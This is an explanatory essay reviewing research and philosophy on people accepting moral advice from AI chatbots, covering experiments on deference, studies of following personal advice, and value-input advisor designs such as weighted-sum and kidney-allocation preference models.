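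In the second study, selfish advice produced larger changes than generous advice, but this may be because people had more room to move toward selfishness. If they started at around 25 on the slider, as people in the third study did, they could move 75 points toward selfishness and only 25 toward generosity. Measured as weight of advice, the 18-point move toward selfishness is then roughly 0.24, and the moves of 6 and 11 points toward generosity are 0.24 and 0.44. On that assumption, selfish advice did not influence people more than generous advice, so the difference in points doesn't show that some people wanted the extra $100 all along and the advice made it easier to admit this.

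Another rival explanation is that people accept advice that fits what they already believe. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people's willingness to act on an AI system's moral verdict depended on how well it fitted their prior beliefs. This might explain why advice moves some people and not others, but it less easily explains why opposite recommendations moved randomly chosen groups in opposite directions.

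The second study also fits poorly with the deference account. Deference usually depends on who is speaking, and before collecting the data, Landes and colleagues had said that an effect of AdviceAI's quality would be the sign that people were responding to the advisor. They found no such effect. They then proposed that people defer based on how a particular answer looks, and designed the third study to test this. The revised idea is reasonable, but it is close to ordinary persuasion by sensible-sounding text.

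A better test would give people a reason they are unlikely to have thought of, then a second dilemma where the same reason applies but AdviceAI offers no advice. People who had accepted the reason should answer the second dilemma differently too, while those who had only deferred to AdviceAI would have no cause to.

### What is wrong with deferring, if anything

Whether it matters that people accept a chatbot's moral advice depends on a dispute in moral philosophy about deference. Hills objects that a person who defers on moral questions lacks moral understanding. Robert Howell is concerned about virtue. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions correctly. A person who relies on it may do the right thing every time, but her moral beliefs have little connection with the rest of her character, and relying on the app may keep her from developing a better character.

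The daughter's case shows why that could matter. Suppose the app correctly tells her that her promise no longer binds her, and she accepts this. A week after the move, her father asks whether she remembers promising. If she knows why the promise lapsed, she has some idea of what she still owes him, perhaps an honest answer or a visit to the old house. Otherwise, she has to ask the app again.

Landes and colleagues list further objections. Iskra Fileva argues that people who defer contribute less to their moral community, and Shannon Brick argues that they are inauthentic. Landes and colleagues also cite evidence that non-philosophers are also uneasy about relying entirely on someone else's moral advice.

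But people have always taken moral advice from friends, books and sermons, and refusing all of it would be foolish. The daughter can also defer only in part, treating a trusted friend's opinion as one piece of evidence while still weighing her own reasons. And a person sometimes has grounds to trust her own judgment less than usual. Someone who stands to gain $100 by breaking a promise may do better to listen to an adviser with no stake in the laptop, for much the same reason that judges do not hear their own cases.

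This defence works only if the adviser is reliable. Landes and colleagues think deference to a language model is especially inappropriate because it produces likely sequences of words without any concern for the truth. But a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and people reasonably rely on one when they have evidence that it is usually right.

The available evidence on moral advice is mostly about whether people like it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The judges, who didn't know which advice was whose, included online participants, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy. They rated the two about equally useful, and chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the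 time when they had to pick one. That is impressive for a model from 2023, but useful, well-written advice can still be wrong.

In the experiments on laptops and footbridges, the researchers assigned the direction of the advice at random, so it carried no information. Participants could not have known this, but they did know whether AdviceAI had made sense a few minutes earlier, and that seems to have had little effect on whether they moved toward its advice. This should trouble even someone who defends deference to reliable advisers, because that defence requires people to defer on the basis of reliability, and these participants seem not to have done so.

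### What people did weeks later

Acting on advice in real life takes more effort than moving a slider in an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied what people did after asking for advice about their own lives. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those people said they had followed its advice.

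These people contributed more than accepting advice requires, since they chose the problem, described it and could object to suggestions. But the researchers found no evidence that people who took more turns, asked more questions or objected more often were more or less likely to follow the advice.

People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake, either. Even for the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The institute used a second model to screen every message and block potentially harmful ones. Without this filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such message. Following the advice was therefore probably safer in the trial than it would be in general.

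The control group makes the 75.6% harder to interpret. These participants also talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, but about a hobby or interest. The chatbot was not instructed to give advice, but it made suggestions anyway, and 59.5% of the group later said they had followed its advice. This control group helps separate the effects of discussing a personal problem from those of a pleasant chat with a machine, but it does not show what people would have done without any advice.

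Chatbots recommend many things that people already mean to do. A man who complains of poor sleep and is told to put his phone away at night may have been planning to. People who said at the end of the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to say later that they had. But people were also somewhat more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, so the advice probably didn't just repeat their plans. The researchers could learn more by preparing advice for some participants, withholding it, and asking three weeks later whether they had done those things anyway.

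These findings rely on participants' own accounts of what they did, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought was expected. "Followed" is also a broad category, since a person who received six suggestions about changing jobs and acted on only one, updating her CV, could truthfully say she had followed the advice.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the control group. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on matters such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up three weeks later. Those who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, but the same was true of people who had followed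 advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. One 20-minute conversation may also have been too little to affect a general measure of well-being three weeks later, even if it helped someone with a specific problem.

### Advice from a chatbot that knows the user

Participants were slightly more likely to say they had followed GPT-4o's advice when it had their demographic details and questionnaire answers (77.7%, compared with 73.6% without them). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that this effect could be larger for commercial chatbots, which may remember months of conversations.

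Later evidence is mixed. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and neither for the control group. After the first day, both personalised groups reported lower uptake of the advice than the control group. Uptake then rose in all three groups, most steeply in the survey-profile group, which nearly caught up.

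The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to already have information about a person may come across as presumptuous. This can't be the full explanation, because on the first day the chatbot in the memory group had nothing to remember. It only had instructions to personalise its replies, and these alone may have made its advice less welcome.

After the fifth day, participants also did a task designed to reveal over-reliance. The chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants decided which to accept. Personalisation did not lead people to accept more of the impossible ones. Over the five days, all three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful, even though the control group's chatbot had not changed, so repetition seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

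### Distrust in surveys and acceptance in practice

People who follow AI advice often say they don't trust it. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, people considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find everyone else hiding in a cellar. They then read a verdict from a human or an AI advisor. The verdicts were the same, but people trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and were more willing to blame someone who followed it.

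The more people agreed with a human advisor, the more they expected to agree with that advisor again, but agreeing with an AI advisor did not raise their expectations in this way. They seemed to treat a good answer from an AI as probably a fluke.

Participants in that study gave a judgment before they saw the verdict and did not give another afterwards, so the results show distrust but not whether anyone resisted the advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), by Scott Claessens and colleagues, examined both trust and the response to advice, with 6,896 people in 12 countries. People generally trusted human advisors more than AI, especially when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it favoured whatever produced the best overall consequences. They still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice, and more so when it appealed to moral rules.

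People's explanations may hide some of the AI's influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who went along with the AI's advice gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer people would die. Those may have been their real reasons. But in the third laptop study, participants largely reported that the advice had not affected their answers, even though their slider responses had shifted as a group.

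Surveys and experiments may give different results because a survey asks people about AI advisors in general, whereas an experiment shows them a particular answer, which often looks sensible. Meincke and colleagues asked one group whether a reader with an ethical dilemma would want advice from a human expert or an AI, and 72.6% preferred the human. Another group saw the actual advice from both, labelled by source, and only 53.2% favoured the human's. The preference for the human was much weaker among people who had read the advice, although the questions differed slightly, since the first was about whom to consult and the second about which advice was more useful.

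Distrust may have more effect earlier, when a person decides whether to ask a machine at all. Most of these experiments skip that step by giving everyone the advice. Outside the laboratory, someone who distrusts chatbots can choose not to consult one. It is unclear how many people avoid chatbots for this reason, but many people do consult them. According to Luettgau and colleagues, surveys and usage data suggest that up to a fifth of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice.

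## An advisor that works from values the user enters

The chatbots in the laptop experiments told people how to treat an uncle but had no information about what those people cared about. Philosophers had already proposed a remedy, the value-input design, in which the advisor works from values the user enters. In exhaustive enhancement, by contrast, people obey the machine.

### Machines that people would obey

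The philosopher Eric Dietrich took this idea furthest, in 2001. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai report in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) that he expected machines to become far better moral reasoners than people, because they could be impartial and take in all the relevant information. He concluded that people should build such machines and let them take over the planet. Volkman and Gabriels note that he called these successors "homo sapiens 2.0" and thought humans were morally obliged to choose their own extinction.

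In 1995, the computer scientist James Gips had made a gentler case, suggesting that machines might reason better about morality than people because they are consistent, never tire and have no emotions. Later writers disagree about the role he wanted these machines to have. Lara cites him as proposing systems that override or correct human decisions, while *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) describes his machines as offering suggestions. If they only offer suggestions, his proposal is closer to recommendation acceptance, because a person can reject them.

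Lara and Deckers raised five objections to exhaustive enhancement. People disagree about which moral theory to build into the machine. Programmers make mistakes, and hardware fails. A computer is not a moral agent, so it cannot make moral decisions. Moral progress would stop if everyone obeyed the machine. People who only obeyed would also lose the ability to reason about morality, and morality would lose much of its value.

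### Which objections better models weaken

Of the objections, the one about moral agency depends most on what computers could do in 2019. Lara and Deckers illustrated it with the example of Geoff, who grew up eating mussels every Friday. On an island, he finds animals that look like mussels but belong to a species nobody has ever seen. He might notice something about them, perhaps something he could never have listed in advance, that changes his mind about cooking them. Lara and Deckers argued that a computer could only apply parameters someone had already specified, and they knew of no computer that was sensitive to people's moral interests.

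Language models do not fit this description, because nobody gives them a list of morally relevant features and they can respond to situations that nobody has described before. Scientific American reported a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's advice in The Ethicist. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of those columns, including Appiah's answers. They avoided this problem by using only dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, and their judges still found the two sources about equally useful. This is much closer to Geoff's situation on the island.

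High ratings do not show that the advice was right, and they have no bearing on the claim that moral judgment requires feeling. Someone who accepts that claim can agree that a model advises better than a philosopher and still deny that it made a moral judgment. But Lara and Deckers also predicted that a computer without feelings would miss what matters in a new case, and this has not held up well.

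The objection about errors also weakens as machines improve. But if everyone obeyed the same machine, each remaining error would affect everyone, and nobody would be in the habit of checking.

The objection about progress is partly out of date, because Lara and Deckers expected a machine to hold a fixed morality, whereas developers can retrain a model. But they also relied on John Stuart Mill's argument that a morality can be challenged only if somebody is free to propose another. A nineteenth-century society that obeyed a machine built on its era's widespread views about slavery would have silenced the people who were changing those views. Volkman and Gabriels add that if people stop thinking about morality themselves, they have nothing to judge the machine's answers by.

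The other two objections apply even if the machine works well. Researchers at MIT asked more than two million people, in a project called the Moral Machine, how a driverless car should choose between possible victims, and found that the answers varied considerably between cultures. Even a better machine's advice would have to agree with some of these answers and conflict with others. Lara and Deckers think that offering several machines built on different theories would make things worse, because people who had left their moral thinking to machines could never settle their disagreements. The objection about lost ability gets stronger as machines improve, since people have more reason to rely on a good one.

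### Two advisors built around the user's values

A value-input design deals with moral disagreement by letting each user supply their own moral values. *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015) proposed a system whose user chooses values from a long list and ranks them by importance. The system would give advice that fits the ranking and warn users about conditions that impair reasoning, such as too little sleep. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes another part of the proposal, a prompter that asks questions such as whether the user expects to feel remorse afterwards.

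*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts with small failures to act on one's own values. Someone who cares about the environment but doesn't know what their empty cup is made of, or which bin's contents will actually get recycled, will often choose the wrong bin by their own standards. Software with the right information could prevent this.

Giubilini and Savulescu based their advisor on the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952, keeping some of its features and changing others. Firth used the observer to explain what moral statements mean. On his theory, to call an act right is roughly to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval.

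| | Firth's ideal observer | Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Every non-moral fact, all in mind at once | The facts that matter given the user's values |
| Standpoint | The same for everyone | The user's |
| Interests | Favours nobody | Favours nobody, unless the user asks it to |
| Emotions | None that sway its judgment | None, though it can advise on when anger or sympathy is fitting |
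| Consistency | Judges consistently | Gives the same advice for the same values, facts and request |
| In other respects | Like an ordinary person | Software that an ordinary person uses |

The most important change is in standpoint. Firth's observer has one verdict for everybody, while the advisor's verdicts take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this."

Giubilini and Savulescu would limit the user's freedom by having a panel of moral experts install "moral filters", so that the advisor never recommends killing or stealing, for example. They accept that killing is occasionally justified, as when it saves others from an attacker. The advisor would be unreliable in those rare cases, but people would be no worse off than without it.

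Users could also leave the choice of principles to experts. People who want to be good Catholics but do not know which principles apply in which circumstances could choose a version that Catholic experts had programmed. A utilitarian philosopher could help program another. People with no moral theory could answer questions about what they consider appropriate in various situations, and the advisor would derive rules from their answers. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) treats the proposal as foundational and describes an attempt to build such an advisor from several language models.

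Savulescu and Maslen claim that their advisor would increase autonomy by helping people overcome their natural psychological limitations. Giubilini and Savulescu also claim that theirs would increase autonomy, and mention people who are committed to equality but whose judgments are still distorted by racist intuitions. These people's own intuitions keep them from living by their values, so a tool that removes this obstacle plausibly makes them more self-governing. The argument assumes that the person has thought about the values they enter and accepts them, but the software does not check this.

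It also fits awkwardly with Giubilini and Savulescu's hope that the advisor will become a moral adviser "and perhaps even persuader". They do not think moral relativism is defensible, and they see an advisor that works from each user's values as a first step away from it. Persuading users with good reasons is compatible with their autonomy, but it requires some idea of what views they ought to reach, and that idea cannot come from the values they entered.

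### A family dinner, in numbers

The simplest way to get from values to advice is a weighted sum. In this invented example, a man chooses between two menus for a family dinner. He divides one point of weight among three values, and the system scores each menu on each value from 0 to 1. A high score for cost means the menu is cheap.

| | His weight | Plant-based menu | Traditional menu |
|---|---|---|---|
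| Animal welfare | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cost | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Family tradition | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The plant-based total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.53, so the system recommends that menu.

If the system had scored the plant-based menu 0.6 for animal welfare and the man's weights had stayed the same, the menu's total would have been 0.43 and the system would have recommended the traditional menu. Any animal welfare score below 0.7 would have reversed the advice.

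A designer could arrive at 0.6 in good faith. Perhaps the traditional menu is mostly grass-fed lamb, and the system counts the insects that farmers kill with pesticides when growing vegetables for the other menu. Whether insects should count is a moral question, but the system presents its answer to the user as a number that looks like data. Nobody asked the man which animals he meant when he said that animal welfare mattered most to him.

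A small change in his weights would also change the recommendation. If he moved 0.06 from animal welfare to family tradition, the traditional menu would win narrowly. So the recommendation depends on both what he enters and what the system adds.

If he only ranks his values, as in Savulescu and Maslen's proposal, he has less control over the advice. Weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 keep the three values in the same order as before, but the totals become 0.475 for the plant-based menu and 0.515 for the traditional one. Two systems with the same ranking and scores could therefore give opposite advice if their designers converted ranks into weights differently.

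Adding up the scores is itself a moral choice, because it allows a low price to make up for an animal's suffering. Someone who thinks no saving could justify slaughter cannot express this with a weight below 1. The daughter in the care-home example has the same difficulty if she believes her promise rules out moving her father, rather than just counting against it.

### Advice the user cannot explain

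Lara and Deckers mainly object that the user does not need to understand how the values lead to the recommendation. The man can see "plant-based menu" on a screen and start shopping without knowing how his values led to it.

This is easy to fix in his case. The system could show him the table and that the advice reverses below 0.7. He could then ask why the score is 0.8 and object to the answer. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that users of real advisors could do the same, because systems based on machine learning are usually too complex for anyone to trace. A language model can give a plausible reason for any score, but that reason may have played no part in producing the score.

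O'Neill and colleagues illustrate the worry about moral deference with a character called Flora, who is thinking of becoming a vegetarian and whose grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. Suppose that eating it is the best choice given Flora's values, and that her assistant advises her to do so. If she eats it only because of that advice, she does the right thing without seeing that refusing would hurt her grandmother.

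The same assistant could instead remind her that she has regretted ignoring the cook's feelings before. She would then eat the chicken for a reason of her own, even though she needed software to remind her of it. So a system that works from the user's values can leave the user with reasons for a decision, but the basic design doesn't guarantee that it will.

A related worry, raised by Lara and Deckers, is that if the advisor stopped working, its user might be little better at making decisions than before. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare this to people who rely on GPS and lose their sense of direction. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026), Nyholm thinks AI can more easily let people act as if they had some special form of intelligence than truly enhance their minds.

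This is a good reason to doubt that the advisor makes people morally better, but it has less to do with who made the decision. Someone who uses an app to find the right bin learns very little about plastics, yet the decision to recycle was entirely theirs. The worry is more serious for Flora, because the assistant supplies the moral part for her. Lara has less reason to separate whether people become morally better from whether they made the decision, since he takes moral enhancement to be an increase in people's ability to make their own decisions.

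### Values that go unquestioned

The advisor starts from the user's ranking and does not evaluate it. Users can change the ranking, but Lara and Deckers expect that they rarely will, especially if they think a reliable machine has endorsed the results. Savulescu and Maslen acknowledged that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add that people tend to consider their own moral values better than other people's, and that users may feel their moral work is done once they have set up the advisor.

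Defenders can point out that the user can still reject the advice, re-rank his values or try another version of the advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the advisor could rank several options by how well they fit the user's values, which gives him more to think about than a single verdict.

Their best reply is that strange advice prompts people to question the principles they entered. Someone who enters utilitarian principles may learn that these require giving half their income to charity. They might decide that a third is enough, and that giving this much is a duty and not just a kindness, which moves them toward narrow reflective equilibrium. Or they might conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and look at rival theories, which moves them toward wide reflective equilibrium.

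But this works only if the advice surprises them. If a man gives family tradition a weight of 0.9, the system will recommend every year that he serve the roast, and nothing will prompt him to reconsider. The mechanism misses bad values that produce comfortable advice, and those values most need questioning. Savulescu and Maslen's prompter could help, and Giubilini and Savulescu want their advisor to suggest alternative values. These additions make the system more interactive, which is roughly what Lara and Deckers asked for.

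Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that surprising advice would have this effect even when the advisor gives it. People judge advice with the same biases that the advisor is supposed to correct, so they favour advice that suits their existing views. A man hoping for lamb will probably find the argument about insects quite convincing, but he would have found it silly if it had counted against the lamb. If the advisor also learned from which recommendations he accepted, it could end up recommending only what he already wanted, which Liu and colleagues call "self-reinforcing cheerleading".

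Among the critics, Lara and Deckers worry that users will accept too much, while Liu and colleagues worry that they will reject whatever they dislike. In the laptop experiments, people on average moved toward the advice but stopped well short of adopting it, which fits neither prediction fully. Both could still be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. Advice presented as following from the user's own values might also be harder to dismiss, because to reject it, the man would have to admit that he cares less about animals than he said.

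### Values that will not hold still

Liu and colleagues also question whether people have a stable set of values to enter. Moral judgments change with how someone describes a case, whether the harm involves physical contact and how certain the outcome is. They also change with experience. For example, watching the video of George Floyd's murder could change how much weight a person gives to racial justice. On this view, people construct their values as they need them, so they could never enter a true set of values, free of bias.

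Giubilini and Savulescu could answer that the advisor exists to smooth out such fluctuations. Liu and colleagues reply that some of the variation is useful. The man might reasonably put family tradition first at what may be his grandmother's last Christmas, and animal welfare first at every other dinner. A system that kept using the weights he entered in January would be consistent but would give him worse advice. He could update the weights, but Liu and colleagues point out that people often notice a change in their values only after acting on outdated advice.

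They thought that an advisor able to follow these shifts might as well be called artificial general intelligence. That estimate soon became outdated, because a user can now explain to a language model in two sentences why this dinner is different. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* makes the related criticism that people often do not recognise the values they hold. This problem is harder to solve by letting people explain themselves, so some later designs infer values from a person's behaviour.

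### What the designer adds

O'Neill and colleagues argue that no advisor can be fully personal. Someone else chose which values to list, how to score the options and in what order to show them, however carefully the user fills in the form. Even the order can affect what people choose. They think it very likely that an advisor would promote some values other than the user's, and that the user could not tell where. A company with something to sell could exploit this, but it would happen even if the designers had no agenda.

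The choice of list can leave out something the user values. Giubilini and Savulescu gave IBM's Watson, which recommended medical treatments, as an example of the technology they had in mind. Liu and colleagues report that IBM shelved the project in 2020 and that the system had used a single criterion, maximising the time a patient survives free of disease. A patient who would accept a higher risk of relapse for milder side effects had no way to tell the system.

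The filters raise a similar problem. Liu and colleagues imagine an advisor with a built-in rule against racial discrimination, which might block a user's preference for supporting minority-owned businesses. A filter against recommending murder doesn't affect most users, but a filter that settles a disputed question replaces the user's values with the designers' wherever the two differ. Giubilini and Savulescu expect exceptions to their filters to be rare, which is believable for filters about killing but much less so for filters about fairness.

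Comparing versions is the defenders' best protection against hidden choices. If the man asks the Catholic advisor, the utilitarian one and his own about his dinner, and they all recommend the same menu, no single designer's assumptions are likely to have determined the recommendation. If they disagree, he learns which assumption to think about. But most people will not make this effort for a dinner, and he can compare only the versions that somebody has decided to build.

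Choosing a version is also a decision. Liu and colleagues recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man deciding whether to go to war or stay home with his mother. If he asks a priest whose views he knows, he has already partly chosen the answer. Sartre concluded that nobody can escape a decision by asking for advice. The argument is convincing when the person can predict the advice. But Giubilini and Savulescu's Catholic user consults the advisor because he does not know what Catholic principles require of him, so he commits himself to a source before he knows its answer.

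Even the user's own contribution may not be sincere, because many other people would be interested in a detailed record of his values. O'Neill and colleagues mention landlords who want to know whether a tenant respects property, and parents checking up on a babysitter. A user who suspects that others will see his ranking has a reason to enter a more respectable one. If he does, the advisor will base its advice on values he does not hold.

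### Whether the system decided

Lara's conclusion that technology "decided for the individual" does not follow from the system's design, because it depends on how a person uses the system. The conclusion fits a user who enters a ranking without much thought and accepts the result. Another user might spend a week on the weights, study the table and reject the score for insects.

Liu and colleagues write that the user, as the final decision maker, has all the power and responsibility. But they deny that the advisor makes the user more autonomous, because the advice comes from an expert with only a "transient and noisy snapshot" of the user's values. These claims are compatible, since the man is responsible for what he serves his family even if he contributed little to the reasoning behind the choice.

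Whether his values or the system's choices settled the menu depends on the numbers. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the recommendation depended on whether the system counted insects. His values narrowed the choice, but a designer's judgment that he never saw decided it. Suppose his sister uses the same software for the same dinner, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The plant-based menu now beats the traditional one by 0.69 to 0.37. It still wins by 0.53 to 0.37 with the lower score for animal welfare, and loses only if that score falls below 0.4. Any remotely reasonable score would have led to the same menu, so her values settled the choice.

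She might have chosen 0.8 because of a documentary she saw the night before. By Lara's standard, a decision based on such an unexamined value would not be autonomous. But the software would not have decided for her, and she might have chosen the same menu without it.

An advisor could distinguish the brother's case from the sister's by calculating how much each score would have to change to alter the recommendation. If a small change would be enough, as in the brother's case, the advisor could show him the assumption that made the difference and ask whether he wants to count insects. He would then contribute some of the reasoning as well as the values.

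## Values learned from a person's choices and writing

The man planning the family dinner had to put numbers on his own values. In other designs, the person never has to state their values, and the system works them out from choices the person makes or things they have written. These are still value-input designs, because the advice is supposed to follow from the person's values.

### A model of one surgeon's judgment

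*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a kidney transplant surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. after a donor died in a car crash. The surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to give surgeons like him a model of the surgeons' own moral judgment, built when they were fully awake.

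Their method starts with a survey in which researchers ask people which facts about patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They merge different names for the same feature, add features that ethicists consider relevant but nobody mentioned, and ask new participants to check the list. In early surveys, almost everyone wanted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success to count. The vast majority wanted to leave out race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about whether a criminal record should count and whether having children or elderly dependents should help a patient.

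Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think people are worse at saying how much each feature should count than at naming the features, so the researchers have participants choose between two invented patients. For example, one might have waited longer while the other would gain more years of life. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which helps show which differences they consider too small to matter. A program finds the weights that best reproduce one person's choices, and researchers test those weights on choices that were not used to find them.

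The next step is to correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. The idea comes from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers can give participants more information and see how their choices change. To reduce racial bias, they can leave out the patients' race. But a postcode can act as a proxy for race, so they would also compare how often otherwise similar Black and white patients get the kidney, and adjust the model if the rates differ.

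Confusion is harder to identify. Someone might give a feature a lot of weight when the screen lists nine features but not when it lists three. She may be overwhelmed, or the feature may matter more in combination with the others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge this difficulty and had not tested all their proposed corrections.

The surgeon would still decide. If the model's prediction matched his first answer, he could be more confident in that answer, and if not, he would have a reason to think again or call the ethics committee. He would contribute the first answer, the earlier choices that trained the model, and the final decision.

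### One pair of patients

A common way to fit the weights is the Bradley-Terry model, which looks only at the differences between the two patients. It multiplies each difference by the person's weight for that feature and adds up the results:

log(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = sum of weight × (A's value − B's value)

The two patients below come from experiments by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. The weights are invented.

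| | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.08 | −0.8 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 20 | 40 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Obesity (0 = underweight, 3 = obese) | 0 | 3 | −3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | | | 0.3 |

The total is above zero, so the model predicts that this person will choose patient A, with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%. If the weight for each year of life were 0.12 instead of 0.08, the total would be −0.1 and the model would narrowly predict patient B.

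A 57% prediction for patient A also implies a 43% chance that the same person would choose patient B. A surgeon who saw only "patient A" on his phone would not know how close the two probabilities were, and he should worry much less about disagreeing with a 57% prediction than with a 95% one.

### Asking the same question twice

Most researchers who learn moral preferences this way survey each person only once. Boerstler and colleagues instead asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

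The 52 people who answered enough questions gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on average for each of the three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time for three hard pairs, including the one in the table. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on this measure, because whichever side came up more often would count as the usual answer. People were much more consistent than that, but only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time for every pair. Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because for the pair in the table people took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds).

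*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people over three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

A person with stable values can still give inconsistent answers. If she is nearly indifferent between the two patients in the table, she will waver over them even if her weights never change. The weights may then describe her accurately even though each answer is partly arbitrary. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the choice still matters to the patients.

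To find out whether the weights themselves changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Predictions from two models of the same person, fitted to different sessions, matched on about 80% of all possible pairs. This was only slightly more than the figure for models of two different people, which was about 73%. For models fitted to computer-generated answers that followed a fixed rule, it was about 89%.

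Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But people, unlike the fixed rule, waver on close calls, which would lower the agreement even if their weights stayed the same. A fairer comparison would use a simulated person with constant weights who wavered as often as the participants did.

Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of change. Models of the same person agreed slightly less the more time passed between sessions (a correlation of −0.12), a pattern that constant random noise would not produce. The average effect was small, but some people's choices became clearly harder to predict. One type of model made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were least steady on both of the study's measures than for the 147 steadiest. In three of four tests, its errors for the unsteady group also increased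 with time since training.

If a person's weights change, a designer has to decide which ones to use. Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. The later weights are better if these participants were working out what they really thought, but the earlier ones are better if they were getting tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot settle this from the choices alone, because they do not include the person's reasons.

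Weights may also be the wrong way to describe how a person decides. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weight cannot express. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Four people changed their opinions during the interview. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes models that learn such rules and reports high accuracy, including on simulated people who followed the rules from the interviews. These models might describe a person's reasoning better, but they would still need updating.

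Fitted weights therefore summarize what someone chose in a particular week. Whether they also represent the person's values depends partly on whether the person would accept them. In the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, the steadiest participants relied on only a few features but tended to say that more mattered. These people may not have known what influenced their choices, or they may have failed to act on considerations they sincerely endorsed.

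Showing people their weights would at least let them respond. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argue that explicit weights can help a hospital ethics committee even if it rejects the advice. A committee that thinks the software gave too little weight to a patient's welfare has to explain why welfare deserves more, and the patient gets a clearer account of the decision.

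### A model trained on a person's own writing

Choosing between pairs of patients takes time and covers only one kind of decision. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Savulescu and three colleagues propose iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics), which would learn a person's values from a much broader record.

The user would choose the training material, which might include diaries, social media posts, answers to ethics questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas and records of behaviour. Developers would then train an existing language model further on this material, a process called fine-tuning. The model could run on the user's own computer to protect their privacy.

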